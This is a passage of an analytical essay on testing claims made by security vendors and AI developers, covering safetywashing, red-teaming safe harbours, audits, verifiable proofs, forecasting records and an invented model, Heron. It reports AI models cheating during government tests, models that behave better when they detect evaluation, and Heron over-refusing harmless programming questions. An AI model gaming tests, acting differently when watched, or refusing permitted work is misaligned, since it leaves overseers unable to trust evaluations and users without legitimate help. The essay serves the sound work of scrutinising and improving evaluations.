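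Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is. That could embarrass a developer that boasts about the score, but in a safety argument, overestimating capability mostly leads to extra caution. Cheating is also direct evidence about safety, since a single case refutes the claim that a model follows the rules it is given.

A model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people.

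Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in the ones it recognises. A developer runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures. Only 300 of those trials could have revealed a problem, and nobody knows which 300. The result therefore supports a failure rate below about one in 100, rather than the one in 1,000 it would support if the model recognised none of the tests.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave well, and AISI caught all five models cheating during tests. A test failure is therefore still strong evidence, though clean results are now somewhat less informative.

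### Safetywashing

A developer can also get a better safety score just by making a model more capable. Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use that term for presenting general gains in capability as gains in safety. It is a form of category relabelling. They looked for it as follows:

1. They ran many models through ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and similar abilities.
2. They combined the results into one capability score for each model, using the weighting that captured as much as possible of the variation between models.
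3. They calculated how closely each safety benchmark followed that score. A correlation of 1 would mean that it ranked the models in the same order, and a correlation near 0 would mean that it measured something unrelated.

Some well-known safety benchmarks had correlations of about 0.8 with capability. One was TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. A model that has learned more facts tends to do better on it, and its developer could announce that the model had become more truthful. Scores on other measures, including some tests of bias, did not rise with capability. More capable models were rated less safe on tests of dangerous knowledge about weapons.

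The method shows only whether a safety score contains much information beyond the capability score. A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that understands instructions better may make fewer dangerous mistakes, which would make its users safer. Random scores would have a low correlation with capability, so a low correlation doesn't guarantee that a benchmark is good.

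Later researchers have built tests that separate capability from safety. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren et al., 2025) elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures it to contradict them. More capable models were more factually accurate, but not more honest under pressure. Zou and colleagues found little connection between an agent's capability and its resistance to attack, and AISI found no clear trend between capability and cheating. It seems that developers have to work on these problems directly, because making models larger does not automatically solve them.

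### Testing without the developer's permission

Outside researchers can do much of this work with an ordinary account, but they may break the developer's terms of use. OpenAI's terms, for example, forbid customers to bypass its safety measures, yet testing those measures requires trying to bypass them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that the threat of a lawsuit or a closed account deters research that would benefit the public. Some developers have programmes for researchers but choose who gets in.

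CrowdStrike's licence had a similar effect when it banned competitive analysis, but AI developers have a better excuse, because they can't easily tell whether someone trying to get instructions for a weapon is a researcher or a criminal. Longpre and colleagues therefore propose that developers promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report dangerous findings responsibly, and not to close their accounts without a fair way to appeal. Universities or other outside bodies could help decide who qualifies. Software companies already make comparable promises to people who report security flaws.

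Legal protection would not give anyone access to internal records. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that besides sending a model questions and reading the answers, auditors should be able to examine its internal workings and read documents about how the developer built and tested it. METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn was unusual because METR saw many internal records but had no access to the unreleased models, whereas most outside researchers have access to a model but not to any records.

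*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a brief check from a long investigation with deep access. Regular audits could also address the weaknesses of METR's arrangement, if the developer could not choose the auditor, drop part of the inspection or decide alone what to redact. Someone other than the developers would have to set these rules, given what happened in antivirus testing, where vendors outnumbered testers in the body that wrote the standard and the testers' complaints about it ended up in court. Auditors would also need far more staff. METR had about two and a half people at one company for eleven weeks, and by the time it published, Anthropic had newer models than the ones in the August report.

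## What the cases share and where AI claims differ

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and one engineer checked 48 malware files, each to find out whether a seller's claim was true. The table lists one claim from each case.

| Case and claim | Could anyone refute it? | Who chose the test material? | Who could publish? | Were there figures for false alarms? | Did the name change? | Later evidence |
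|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIEM: identifies the true threats | Yes, by staging attacks, but few people did | Magazine reviewers, for a few tasks | The reviewers | Seldom | Yes, several times | Good for storing logs; share of attacks missed unknown |
| Behaviour analytics: finds what rules miss | Hardly, as vendors gave no rate | Researchers, mostly using simulated employees | The researchers | From researchers, seldom from vendors | Yes | Google's own system caught insiders; no public comparison of products |
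| Next-generation antivirus: catches new malware | Yes | Vendors in sales trials, laboratories in public tests | Laboratories, despite a lawsuit | Yes, often apart from the protection score | Yes, with a real technical change | Good protection, sometimes with many false alarms |
| MITRE's rounds: 100% detection | Yes, from the published grades | MITRE | MITRE | From 2024 | No | Some perfect scores counted steps that raised no alert |
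| Microsoft's phishing agent: 6.5 times more malicious emails | Yes, from Microsoft's own paper | Microsoft | Microsoft | Yes | No | Saves time; may let more attacks through |
| Evolv: detects all weapons | Yes, with one missed weapon | Evolv in part, the FTC alleged | The test centre, allegedly after removing bad results | In New York's subway trial | Yes, from metal detector | Missed a knife, flagged laptops |
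| Workado: 98.3% accurate | Yes, with ordinary text | The students who built the model | The students | Only indirectly | No | At best 74.5% on general text |
| Mythos Preview: a leap in hacking ability | Yes | Anthropic, AISI and university researchers | All of them | Yes, a month later | No | True of exploiting flaws, unproven for finding them |
| Anthropic: low risk from automated research | Not the rating itself | Anthropic and METR | METR, except for what Anthropic withheld | Does not apply | No | METR agreed about the risk, but put the speed-up near Anthropic's threshold |

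Most of these cases left a record because somebody ran a test, sued or complained. They are not a random sample, so the number of rows with a given fault doesn't show how common that fault is.

### Three patterns and the cases that break them

The lack of independent tests seems to have done the most harm. Outsiders chose the test material and published the results for antivirus, MITRE's rounds and much of the work on Mythos Preview, and those rows have a fairly definite answer in the last column. Nobody did the same for SIEM or commercial behaviour analytics, and buyers still don't know what share of attacks those products miss.

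Independence did not guarantee a good test, though. NSS Labs controlled its own test of CrowdStrike's Falcon and got the settings wrong. MITRE was independent from the start but took six years to start counting false alarms. Microsoft controlled everything about its phishing trial, yet published enough detail for a reader to refute its advertisement.

Unfalsifiable claims are less common in the table than the industry's slogans suggest. Only the risk rating and the behaviour analytics promise were nearly impossible to refute as worded. Evolv and Workado made plain claims that one missed weapon or an afternoon of testing could contradict. Most of these vendors benefited more from missing data than from vague wording. The distinction affects what a buyer should do, because more testing can settle a claim of "98.3% accurate" but not one of "low risk".

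Four rows, all about security products, involve relabelling. In the antivirus row, the new name came with a real improvement, so a new name isn't evidence that a product is bad, though it is a reason to look up its record under the old name. MITRE's participants and Workado misled people without relabelling anything.

AI developers also relabel their work. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" has been a marketing term since John McCarthy and colleagues used it in a 1955 funding proposal, partly to set their work apart from the rival field of cybernetics. The term now covers protein prediction, chess programs, transcription and chatbots, so a success in one can make another seem more capable. This is a fair warning about a company that markets a spreadsheet as "AI", but less persuasive about the leading models, because a single model can now write software, attack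 networks and do mathematics.

Relabelling can also happen in claims about safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have borrowed the vocabulary of safety engineering while weakening its risk thresholds, and that the original thresholds would rule out many AI systems for military use. A reader who knows "safety case" from nuclear power or railways may assume that an AI developer's safety case meets a similar standard.

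### Results that anyone can check

Outsiders can test AI models much more easily than they could test SIEM software, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Anyone can ask most models a hundred questions for very little money, so exaggerated claims about everyday abilities seldom last long. Claims about rare failures are harder to check because they take thousands of trials to test, and outsiders cannot test models that a developer has not released.

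Some AI results can be checked without trusting a tester. In November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For large grids, the determinant has a shortcut. The proofs establish that the permanent has no such shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size.

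Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a proof checker, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson noted that month. The check works as follows:

1. A person or an AI writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in Lean's formal language.
2. A small program tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. If one step fails, it rejects the proof.
3. People read the definitions and the theorem, which are usually much shorter than the proof, to confirm that they express what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP.

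Mathematicians set this test almost fifty years ago, and anyone can rerun the check and publish the result. A false proof could pass only through a bug in the checker or a mistake in the definitions. The seL4 kernel's proof did not protect it against Spectre because its guarantees left something out. Such a gap is much less dangerous here, since no attacker gains anything from what a conjecture leaves out.

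Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* argues that AI's results in mathematics can be checked, but its abilities in other areas are growing faster than anyone can verify them. It calls for public, standardised testing tools.

Lean also can't check how a proof was produced, including how many attempts failed and how much people helped. Other AI demonstrations have the same gap. In *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) question one such claim and stress the importance of independent evaluation. Anyone with the software can see whether an operating system starts, but checking what it cost to build, or how much of the work the agents did themselves, requires project records.

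### What makes AI claims harder to judge

Security vendors renamed their products faster than they changed the underlying techniques. AI developers often do the opposite, and may replace a model within months while keeping the family name. When an AI developer says that a poor result came from last year's version, the objection is therefore often fair, though it would be suspicious from a security vendor. Safety tests that found no problems go out of date just as quickly. An outside review that takes six months may describe a model that few people still use, so it helps to have tests that somebody can rerun on each new version.

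A model may also behave differently when it detects signs that it is being tested. Malware analysts face a similar problem because some malware does nothing when it detects an analyst's machine, so they make the test machine look like an ordinary office computer. AI testers can try the same thing, but they need realistic conversations and tasks as well as a realistic machine, and a more capable model may be better at telling a test from real use.

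AI developers' motives are also harder to judge. Security vendors sold fear of attackers, but no antivirus company advertised its own product as too dangerous to release. People usually trust a statement more when it seems to hurt the speaker. But calling a model dangerous may also impress investors or encourage rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, so an AI developer's warnings don't deserve that extra trust. Outsiders can ask for a demonstration, though, and Anthropic's warning about exploits held up when they did.

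### What the forecasters missed

After twenty years of exaggerated security products, it is tempting to treat heavy promotion as a sign that a technology is weak. The recent record of AI forecasts counts against that. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months:

| | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
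| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
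| AI solves a famous open maths problem | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. When Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted the advances in mathematics in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

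The five missed forecasts are much weaker evidence than they would be if each miss had a separate cause. Todd explains that AI progress sped up in 2024 and that nobody knew in early 2025 whether this would last. Everyone who bet on a return to the slower trend was wrong about several things at once. Todd also had a reason to notice forecasts that were too low, having argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030. This is a smaller concern, because most of the forecasts have dates and numbers that readers can compare with public results.

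Company leaders were the main group to expect too much, and they were only slightly too optimistic. Todd found that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18. That is a good record for forecasting where the technology is going, but less good for a customer who signs a one-year contract to get a promised feature, which could arrive as late as six months after the contract ends.

Forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. A technology can beat expectations on tests while much of its advertising is false. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* likewise finds real breakthroughs alongside widespread "AI washing", or exaggerating how much AI a product contains.

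### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Most of Todd's examples are tasks whose answers a program or an expert can mark right or wrong. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents carry out research and write papers, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

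This doesn't contradict Todd, because Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly. It also doesn't show that agents can't do research, since better tools or instructions might have produced better papers. The researchers call these first results and plan to repeat the test with newer models.

If they are right about the gap, though, the public evidence makes AI look more capable than it is. Tasks that a program can mark are the easiest for developers to train a model on and for outsiders to test it on. The results that people trust most therefore come from the work AI does best. Much of a SOC's work is harder to check. For example, when an analyst closes an alert, often nobody learns whether that was correct.

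Even when a task has a right answer, a good score may not carry over to a real workplace. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the example of software from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and flooded doctors with false alerts. This failure resembles those in the history of SIEM.

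### Sixty years of security standards

Buyers can't investigate every claim themselves, so governments and industries try to set standards and test products against them. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, a study for Microsoft, Baker traces this idea in computer security to the 1960s. Several people had begun to use the same computer at once, and military and intelligence customers worried about who could see their secrets. Many experts thought the answer was to set standards and enforce them with tests. Baker writes that this is still the closest thing to an answer, but "at best a partial success". Heiswrites that its history may show how AI standards will succeed and fail.

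The Orange Book was a set of US government criteria for evaluating the security of commercial computer systems. The government and vendors invested heavily in it. But Lipner (2015) recounts in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the criteria and the model of security behind them largely fell out of use, and calls this a cautionary tale for people who want to mandate better security.

A standard is also of little use if nothing can fail it. *NISTs Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes how US efforts to set software standards in the 1970s and 1980s failed, and how frameworks without concrete metrics replaced them. It is very hard for a product to fail a standard that requires "a process for managing ransomware risk", unlike one that requires it to block 95% of new ransomware samples. Yet such frameworks can carry legal weight. An Ohio law gives businesses a defence against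 some data breach lawsuits if they follow a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is now also responsible for much of the US government's work on AI standards.

Even a concrete standard is hard to apply to products that keep changing. A former director of the US scheme that certifies security products told Active Cyber (2026) that the scheme evaluates a product as it stands at one point in time. Cloud services change constantly, so testers have to ask which version to examine. Most leading AI models are cloud services too, and a developer can change one overnight without users installing anything.

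Others draw a more hopeful lesson. In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, credits security with turning good practice into standards that adapt, and thinks AI can do the same. Stewart Gloster and Baker differ partly in emphasis, since a partial success is better than nothing. Settling the disagreement would require comparing breaches with and without the standards, and Herley explains why such comparisons seldom give a clear answer.

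Baker's most practical point may be that early design choices are hard to undo. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*, which summarises eight studies including Baker's, reports that the experts agreed on this. The US government is making some of those choices now. According to Just Security, a presidential order tells the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, and the results would determine which models the government reviews before release. There is good reason to keep the test secret, because a public one could help attackers and let developers train for it. But the review is voluntary, which Just Security calls the order's main flaw. MITRE's test was also voluntary, and many vendors dropped out, but its readers could at least see which ones.

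### Six questions for any claim

The columns of the table become questions that a buyer, journalist or official can put to a seller:

1. What result would show that the claim is wrong, and by what date?
2. Who chose the test material, and had the maker seen it before?
3. Who judged the results, and who could have stopped their publication?
4. How often did the system make the opposite mistake, such as flagging harmless files or refusing harmless requests?
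5. What did the same technique achieve under its earlier names?
6. Has anyone repeated the test on the version now on sale, in the kind of work the buyer needs it for?

On question 3, buyers of AI products should ask how the vendor knows an answer was correct. Forrester's *Gold Rush Or Fool's Gold?* lists six methods vendors use. One is to let customers rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. This can't catch an agent that wrongly clears an attack, because the analyst doesn't know anything is wrong. Another is to have a second language model check the first, but the second model also makes mistakes. Forrester prefers to have experts check every answer, but that uses up much of the labour the product is supposed to save.

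Here are the questions applied to two claims about Heron, an imaginary model from an imaginary developer called Larkfield.

An invented example of a capability claim is "Heron can find errors in company accounts that auditors missed." Larkfield ran the model on 200 sets of published accounts, and it reported errors in 30. Independent accountants checked all 30 and confirmed errors in 18. One would have been enough to make the claim true. Larkfield chose the accounts, but that doesn't matter for showing that Heron can find such errors.

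How Larkfield chose its 200 sets matters a great deal to an accounting firm that wants to rely on Heron, because Larkfield may have tried 2,000 and shown the best 200. Twelve of the 30 reports were false alarms, and at three hours each they would waste 36 hours of an accountant's time. Nobody knows how many errors Heron missed. The firm could plant 50 errors in old accounts, then run both Heron and the software it already uses to flag odd entries. If Heron finds 20 and the old software finds 15, Heron may be worth having as an extra check, but it can't replace the auditors. The firm can keep the planted errors private and use them again when Larkfield updates the model.

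In an invented example, the safety claim is that "Heron will not help anyone write malware," and Larkfield reports that Heron refused all 5,000 harmful requests in a test. A single piece of working malware from Heron would refute the claim. If the requests were independent, the result would support a failure rate below 0.06% on requests of that kind. But Larkfield's staff wrote only 50 requests and had software reword each one 100 times. If Heron treats all the versions of a request alike, the test is closer to 50 trials than 5,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 6%.

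Heron also refused 400 of 1,000 harmless questions from programmers. A model that refused everything would have scored perfectly on Larkfield's test, so part of the good result may come from Heron being too quick to refuse. Larkfield's terms forbid customers to publish attempts to get around its safeguards, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence. Larkfield ran the test in March, then updated the model in June and gave it the ability to run code.

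Larkfield has therefore shown that the March version usually refused plain requests for malware. To support a stronger claim, it could give 20 outside specialists two weeks with the current version, pay them for every success and let them publish their findings once it has had time to fix the problems. Until it runs such a test, a customer should assume that a determined person can get Heron to produce malware.
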